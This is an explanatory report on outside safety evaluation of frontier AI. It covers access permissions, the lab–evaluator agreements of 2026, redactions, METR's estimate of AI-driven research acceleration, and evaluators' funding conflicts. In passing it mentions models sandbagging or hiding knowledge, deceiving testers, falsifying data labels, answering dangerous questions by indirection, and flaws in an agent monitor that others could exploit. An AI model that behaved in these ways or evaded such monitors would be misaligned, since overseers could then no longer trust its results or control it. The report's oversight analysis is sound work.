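Some developers sell fine-tuning to customers, but this only partly replaces special access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud. They list unfiltered fine-tuning as a separate permission for evaluators, and the sandbagging game shows why the filter matters. To reveal a model's hidden knowledge of weapons, an evaluator needs to train it on correct answers about them, and a service that rejects harmful training examples will block that test.

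Differences in what companies permit can also prevent comparisons. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could teach models to report their hidden objectives. The researchers wanted to compare this with prefilled answers on the same commercial model, but only Anthropic's API supported prefilling, and it did not allow fine-tuning. They instead fine-tuned OpenAI's models and compared the result with a weaker form of prefilling, then tried the stronger form separately on Claude Sonnet 4. The companies' ordinary product decisions determined which experiment was possible, though neither company had refused a request to test its models' safety.

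Anyone with enough computing power can run both tests on an open-weight model. This is why AuditBench and the sandbagging game used Meta's Llama 3.3, and Pando used Google's Gemma 2. For such models, the score after fine-tuning is a practical measure of risk, because users can fine-tune them too. For a closed model, the same score describes what could happen if someone stole the weights or got harmful examples past the filter of a fine-tuning service.

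Open-weight models can also help evaluators judge their tests of closed ones. An evaluator can run a query-only test on an open model, fine-tune the model, and run the test again. If prompting alone missed half of the ability that fine-tuning revealed, the evaluator has reason to distrust a low score from the same prompts on a closed model. The evaluator can't use the size of that gap to correct the closed model's score, because the closed model may have had different safety training or may be better at recognizing tests. Measuring the gap on the closed model itself requires its developer's permission to fine-tune it.

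### Leaks and misuse

Deeper access carries risks that querying does not. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients (which show how small changes would affect a model's output) could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. An evaluator who recovers a dangerous ability by fine-tuning has also produced a more dangerous version of the model and a set of training examples that would help others do the same.

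Attackers could also exploit an honest evaluator's access. Tlaie and Farrell favor deeper access, but their 2025 paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, identifies model theft, tampering and the removal of confidential data as threats to remote evaluations. The attackers could include governments with advanced hacking abilities, and a small nonprofit could be an easier target than the developer. Tlaie and Farrell preferred testing at the developer's premises but considered it unfeasible at the time. By late 2026, Apollo was preparing to embed staff at OpenAI, so on-site testing has proved at least partly feasible.

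These risks are a much stronger reason to withhold weights than to refuse the other permissions. An evaluator can read a model's reasoning, query a helpful-only version or use a steerable endpoint while the model stays on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning can happen there too, and the developer can delete the altered copy afterward. Unrestricted access to activations is harder to justify because it exposes more of the model and the benchmarks show uneven benefits. The security argument therefore applies fully to only some of these permissions, even if a developer uses it to refuse them all.

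## What do access agreements let evaluators examine and publish?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. The agreements that followed in October and November fell short to different degrees. They also contain terms that affect what the public learns even when nobody edits an evaluator's report.

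### The September pledges

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the first pledge, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", meaning access close to that of company staff who do comparable work. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks, and said Anthropic would take this step whether or not its competitors did.

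Sam Altman of OpenAI responded with a similar pledge on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had recently alarmed the field (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before findings are published. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's later agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not Altman's pledge.

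In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. Gyges wrote that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that any authority it had there would last only as long as Anthropic wanted. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Of these objections, the one about authority is the hardest to resolve through better access terms. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for a regulator, and the bank cannot end the arrangement when it dislikes a report.

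### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept a right to require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

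OpenAI announced its agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, had already described its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Duration and staff | Unreleased models |
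|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including AI's effect on the speed of research | Ongoing; six people | Internal performance data, but not unrestricted access to the models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; six people | Selected models and training snapshots |
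| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | At least one internal-only model, but no published results about it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Snapshots from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals, to help monitor and debug training | — | Models in training |

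METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks much like contract work. Such work may be useful, but it does not give the public an independent check.

The companies also set different terms for people and publications. Most of the detail about OpenAI comes from Apollo and Transluce. A dash in either table means that detail is missing, not that no rule exists.

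| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has screened for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews for METR's November assessment | Apollo may talk to pre-approved employees, but must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
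| Redaction | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment | Confidential information, but in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Delay | — | OpenAI may request a delay before publication |
| Disputes | — | Transluce can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Transluce may ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

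### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI's 2025 sample terms required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The effect could be small. When METR reported on GPT-5 that August, it withheld some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, and some context about an interim report. Speaking for METR in a reply to a reader, Sato said none of these cuts had affected the conclusions.

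At Anthropic, METR began by reviewing the company's own risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR was more critical the following May, when it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low (METR, 2026). The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original, so Anthropic could not remove the criticism from the public record by revising its report.

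As late as October 2026, Anthropic could still veto some of METR's work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it. Their review had started under the older terms and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

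Two weeks later, METR published an assessment that Anthropic could redact but not veto, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR had seen far more in the second case, so Anthropic had far more to protect. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer interferes, since an evaluator who sees nothing sensitive can publish everything it knows.

### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

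METR published its heavily redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the research that produces better AI. If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than regulators or safety researchers expect. AI companies hold much of the evidence on this.

The work lasted from August 12 to October 29, so it began before Amodei's pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also saw the results of employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).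 METR took no payment, which is its standard policy according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen in two periods:

acceleration = (rise per year since October 2025) / (rise per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

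A result of 1 would mean progress had continued at its old pace. METR got 1.9, or nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The result depended considerably on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
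| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. But models already get nearly everything right on some benchmarks, which can hide further improvement. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how well they apply to messier work.

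METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

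METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

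Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is serious because a rival would learn a lot from details of what speeds up research at a leading company, and METR's finding is worrying partly because progress is already fast. Unfortunately, those details would also help readers judge whether METR is right.

Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR itself considered ideal. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain. Another team might have published a different number from the same records, so readers lose more by not seeing them than they would if the evidence were clear-cut.

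Midway through the project, Anthropic also narrowed the scope by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

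AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

### Two versions of the August risk report

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The article also reported the company's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems.

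METR had the private version of the same report, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR's own calculation from the private figures put the acceleration at 1.97 on one leading indicator.

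METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration assessment, concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

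Anthropic's public sentence fairly summarized its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. Readers of the public version had no reason to suspect that Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor was already above two.

METR's headline figure can't be used directly to judge Anthropic's August statement, because the two measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress, while Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR's estimates allow a rough conversion. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so the speed-up from AI is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. An overall acceleration of 1.3 would give a speed-up from AI of about 1.2, and an acceleration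 of 3 would give about 2.1. This assumes that the contributions of AI and other factors add up, which they may not. On these numbers, Anthropic could have been right and still much too confident.

The reviewers could see the discrepancy only because they had deep access. Someone who had only the public report could have criticized its reasoning, as METR did with the February report, but could not have known that Anthropic's private wording was more cautious. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, and it apparently let the embarrassing comparison stand. That counts in its favor and fits its claim that it was protecting technical information rather than its reputation, although readers cannot inspect the other redactions to check whether they fit too.

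### How OpenAI's terms can shape a report

A redaction at least leaves a gap that evaluators can point to, but some of OpenAI's terms take effect earlier, while evaluators are still working out what they can say.

Apollo may not publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can look for logs that confirm this. If its access does not include those logs, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not repeat what the engineer said.

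This rule is reasonable in that employees can misremember or know only part of a story, while a formal statement is usually better evidence than a casual remark and puts the company on record. But the rule also lets OpenAI choose which unproven remarks can be published. If OpenAI confirms reassuring remarks more readily than worrying ones, the published record will be skewed even though every sentence in it is true. When OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, readers cannot tell whether the claim was false, confidential or merely unwelcome.

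The restrictions on whom Apollo may talk to affect an earlier stage, when evaluators decide what to examine. Meta's 2020 election study showed that outsiders need employees who can tell them what to ask. Von Arx likewise told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can request conversations with people it has not yet approved. That helps when Apollo knows whom to ask for, but it helps less when an employee has noticed something odd and would mention it only in private.

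Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. If the internal model deceived its testers in 20% of trials and a released model did so in 2%, Transluce could publish only the 2% figure. Its report would be accurate about the released model but would give readers no sign of the worse result. The public has no other way to examine unreleased models, though OpenAI may well have competitive reasons for keeping them secret.

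Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has some power to intervene, would therefore learn about the 20%. Customers, governments and other researchers would have to rely on the committee to act.

Delaying publication has a clearer safety benefit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Publishing such flaws before the repairs could show others how to get around the monitor. A delay does more harm when the finding bears on an upcoming decision, such as whether to release a model, because readers may learn of the finding only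 after the decision, together with the company's assurance that it has fixed the problem.

### The dispute over Apollo's pilot

The scope of an assessment can matter more than any of its publication terms. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing required the same access as an employee. It accepted less access for its pilot with OpenAI and acknowledged that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

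By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot further. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on December 4, quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

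OpenAI pointed out that the pilot included models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. This is consistent with Meinke's complaint, because a company can hand over many kinds of records about a small part of its work. In November, OpenAI had also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Starting small is defensible for a pilot, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's pledge, which Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, called "an awkward overpromise".

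The narrow scope limits what Apollo can conclude about the claims it set out to check, including that training did not reward subversion and that models never attempted it during internal use. A single counterexample would disprove either claim, and Apollo might find one even in a small sample. But finding none in a small sample would not confirm either claim.

A rough calculation shows how much reassurance is lost. Suppose there is a 20% chance that training has a problem, which would be in just one of five equally likely parts. Apollo can examine one part, and would detect a problem there 90% of the time. Its chance of finding an existing problem is 0.9/5, or 18%. If it finds nothing, the risk falls from 20% to only about 17%. If it examined all five parts equally well and found nothing, the risk would fall to about 2.4%.

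The result would be better if Apollo could examine the part most likely to contain a problem. OpenAI's plan for METR has some of this advantage, since it covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The result would be worse if OpenAI chose a part it already knew had no problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but an evaluator that chooses the part itself does not have to rule it out.

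### The right to disclose restrictions

Apollo Research could make its complaint because its agreement allows it to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. METR's recent agreement with Anthropic lets it disclose whether the company made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Transluce can go further in one respect and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

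These rights make it harder for a developer to report a bad result as clean. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test catches 180 of the 200 dangerous ones. If developers hide 60 of those findings and report the models as clean, about 9% of the clean reports are for dangerous models.

Now suppose evaluators must say when redactions have significantly affected a report. Suppose too that developers make significant redactions for innocent reasons in 30% of the cases where the test found nothing. Readers can then separate the reports:

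| Report | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger reported, no significant redactions | 14 | 560 | 2.4% |
| No danger reported, significant redactions | 66 | 240 | 22% |

The disclosure restores the full value of the unredacted reports but does much less for the redacted ones. A reader who sees a redaction would put the risk at 22%, barely above the 20% they would have assumed without any test. If developers redacted only to hide bad findings, every redaction would be a warning. But they also redact to protect legitimate secrets, so most redacted reports in this example concern harmless models.

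METR's acceleration assessment was a milder case, because Anthropic removed evidence but not the conclusion. Readers could see from METR's disclosure which parts of the argument they had to take on trust, but they could not recalculate the estimate or find a mistake in METR's reasoning. A second evaluator with the same access could do both without revealing anything to competitors.

Readers learn even less from a permanent restriction than from a redaction. Transluce cannot publish any results, good or bad, about internal-only models, so readers can't infer from the rule what it found. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which might hint at a problem without identifying it.

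Evaluators also cannot disclose limits they do not know about. Transluce can list the records OpenAI refused to provide, but not the ones Transluce never thought to request. The academics in Meta's election study had this problem with the network data.

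## Do payment and free compute soften what evaluators report?

Even with generous access terms, an evaluator may have financial reasons to go easy on a developer. Some developers pay evaluators fees or give them grants. More supply free compute, the processing power needed to run a model, usually as credits for API queries. Transluce, whose evaluators are embedded at OpenAI for a pilot, takes no payment for the work, but OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and a workspace.

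As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether payment or free compute from developers changes what evaluators report about AI safety. The strongest evidence that it could have this effect comes from other kinds of inspection.

### What evaluators accept

METR has one of the strictest policies. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a looser rule that let such employees donate if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR still uses "significant free tokens" from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

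Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take funding from developers and their employees if it discloses the funding. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies gave nothing. An employee who donates may well want stricter oversight of their employer, but a donor who holds shares in Anthropic could also profit from a damaging report about OpenAI. The policy addresses this possibility by requiring Transluce to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees alongside its results.

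Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its work, refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a pandemic, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether they did. It also licenses its tests to several developers, according to its *2025 in Review*.

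| Evaluator | Cash from developers | Donations from developers' employees | Free compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Transluce | Allowed, but no paid evaluations as of November 2026 | 38% of revenue in 2025 | Allowed with disclosure |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | — | — |
| SecureBio | Costs of some assessments, and license fees | — | — |
| AVERI | Refused | Refused from executives | Accepted from six companies |

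A dash means the policies described above do not cover the point. AVERI is an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as the sources of its credits.

Evaluators who refuse cash but accept credits are drawing a reasonable distinction. Cash pays salaries, so losing it could close an organization, while credits for a particular test mostly cover the cost of running it. The distinction is weaker when an evaluator uses free tokens for everyday research. Barnes listed such ongoing access among METR's conflicting incentives. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend operationally on a developer, and an organization that does much of its work with donated tokens could become dependent in this way.

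### Firms with other business to protect

For a large company, the fee may matter less than the rest of its relationship with the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Accenture, a consultancy with annual revenue of about $70 billion, would survive the loss of this work. But it also sells services that help businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 staff on Claude. A harsh report on Claude could hurt its sales of those services even if Anthropic never complained.

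The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, asks developers to avoid evaluators with which they have other significant business. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition. The letter permits ordinary fees, provided they do not depend on the findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

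Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, has a different conflict of interest. It is a for-profit company that sells interpretability tools, so OpenAI is a potential customer. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also has a stake in Goodfire, having taken part in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. These interests give Goodfire opposing incentives, and there's no reason to assume that they cancel out.

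Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that a separate team would develop safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Apollo's published norms predate this change and do not mention product sales. If a developer bought the software, Apollo would be evaluating one of its own customers.

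Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that even a ban on company money would not solve the problem. He traced connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less.

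His evidence shows that the connections exist, which matters for public trust, but not that they make reports more favorable. Much of the money comes from people who fear AI and might prefer alarming findings. Shared funders could also steer evaluators toward the same few risks, such as loss of control, and away from others, such as discrimination. A developer might be content with that focus even if every report on loss of control were severe.

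### What a compute grant buys

Evaluators need compute because testing AI agents is expensive. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total. An academic group could raise that sum once, but would struggle to do so for every new model.

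The next table shows what different amounts of credit would buy for one model on one type of task. It uses the leaderboard's average cost and an invented cost of $50 for a much longer task. The upper bounds, calculated with the 3/*n* rule, are the highest failure rates still plausible after *n* tests with no failures.

| Credits | Attempts at $1.84 | Upper bound | Attempts at $50 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
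| $1,000 | 543 | 0.6% | 20 | 15% |
| $10,000 | 5,435 | 0.06% | 200 | 1.5% |
| $40,000 | 21,739 | 0.014% | 800 | 0.4% |
| $120,000 | 65,217 | 0.005% | 2,400 | 0.13% |

OpenAI's credit program for outside researchers has typically offered at most $1,000. With that, an evaluator can check for common failures on short tasks but learn little about long ones. Repeating the 10,000 runs that revealed GPT-6 Astra's rare falsification of data labels would cost about $18,400 at the leaderboard's average price per run, or $500,000 at $50 per run.

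Credits do not give evaluators earlier access, unfiltered versions of a model or permission to fine-tune it. They also do not pay for staff. Barnes called hiring the central constraint on METR's work, because METR competes for researchers with companies that pay far more. Credits can also influence what evaluators study, because the credits work only on the donor's models. An evaluator with credits from one developer will tend to publish more findings about that developer, favorable or not, and fewer about its competitors. AVERI reduces this problem by taking credits from six companies.

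AI developers also give free access to future evaluators. MATS trains people for careers in AI safety research, and its *Financial Transparency* lists access to ChatGPT Pro and to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, with an estimated value of $120,000 in March 2026. Such a gift probably costs OpenAI less than that, since serving a few more users is cheap, but a small organization could have to pay full price to replace it.

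### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they inspect comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

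They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. The control plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the other plants, the experiment changed the rules in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
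- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but according to the back-checks, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

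A clean report under the old system was almost uninformative. Of every 100 plants, 59 exceeded the limit and seven were reported as exceeding it. If all seven reports were correct, 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports were also in violation, or 56%. A clean report would therefore have lowered an informed reader's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%. If the new rules removed 80% of the false clean reports, about 10 of the 51 plants that still had clean reports would have been in violation, or 20%. This figure is rough because the 80% reduction covers several pollutants.

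Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The difference therefore came mainly from the rules, not from the researchers choosing more honest auditors.

### Which parts carry over to AI

AI developers have the same power that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, since they choose their evaluators and need not invite them back. Apollo and SecureBio resemble the pollution auditors more closely than METR does, because they charge fees. But the plants in Gujarat mostly wanted a cheap certificate, and few people outside the regulator read the results. An AI evaluator's main asset is its credibility with the public and other researchers, and a developer gains little from a favorable report that nobody believes, so both have a reason to avoid obvious whitewashing. Readers would be less likely to notice subtle softening, so it would damage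 that credibility less.

A central pool would remove dependence on fees but not on access. The Gujarat auditors needed to enter plants and take samples, but the regulator required plants to have audits. METR takes no money from Anthropic, yet it still needs Anthropic's permission to see internal data. Random assignment would also be harder, because qualified pollution auditors are largely interchangeable, while a biosecurity specialist cannot replace a team that tests models for deception.

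Back-checks work well for query tests of public models, which a second team can repeat cheaply, but less well for tests of internal models, which need the developer's cooperation. Some findings also depend on judgment, such as whether a passage of reasoning shows an intention to deceive. There is no agreed way to measure this, so two honest teams could disagree.

The effect on pollution may be the hardest to reproduce. A regulator could penalize plants for exceeding a legal limit. When an evaluator reports that a model deceives its testers in 2% of trials, there is usually no legal limit to compare that figure with. The developer may fix the problem, delay the release or do nothing.

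Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. This matters for AI because evaluators' independence policies mostly concern money. If the back-checks caused most of the effect in Gujarat, refusing fees will achieve much less than the headline result suggests, unless someone also rechecks the reports.

### FrontierMath

The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation concerned a mathematics benchmark rather than a safety test. In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original, very difficult problems, of which the leading models solved fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch then updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

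OpenAI had funded the project and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Its agreement with Epoch had barred the group from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards, and some said they might not have contributed if they had known. The dispute became public in January 2025, when one of Epoch's contractors complained in an online post.

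Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so it could check whether a model did suspiciously well on the problems OpenAI had seen in full. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI could study the problems while its competitors could not, and a company can benefit from that without training on them, for instance by learning which kinds of problem its model does poorly on.

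Epoch published a result unfavorable to OpenAI despite receiving its funding. In April 2025, it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Still, Epoch could have avoided drawing attention to the gap if it had wanted to please its funder.

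The damage in this case came from a confidentiality term attached to the funding. Readers in November 2024 could not take OpenAI's role into account because they did not know about it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now describes the organization's funders.

### Evidence from paid safety evaluations

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is a stronger test of whether money keeps evaluators from reporting problems. OpenAI paid for the work, and the OpenAI Foundation was considering a grant to a separate SecureBio division that detects disease outbreaks. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board. While the grant was pending, SecureBio published its assessment, which described a serious weakness. On several benchmarks, the model seemed to deflect a dangerous question but then answered it by solving a closely related problem. The foundation later awarded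 the grant, worth $17.2 million.

This shows that a paid evaluator can publish bad news at a sensitive time, but not whether the report would have been harsher without the money, because there is no unpaid version to compare it with. An evaluator might also report the most serious problem but unknowingly soften its description of a lesser one.

Experiments with experts in other fields suggest that payment and free compute can soften what evaluators report. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The experts used standard scoring methods, and the bias was larger on the one that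 required more subjective judgment. If the same holds in AI evaluation, a count of correct answers would be less prone to this bias than a verdict on whether a model's behavior is "concerning".

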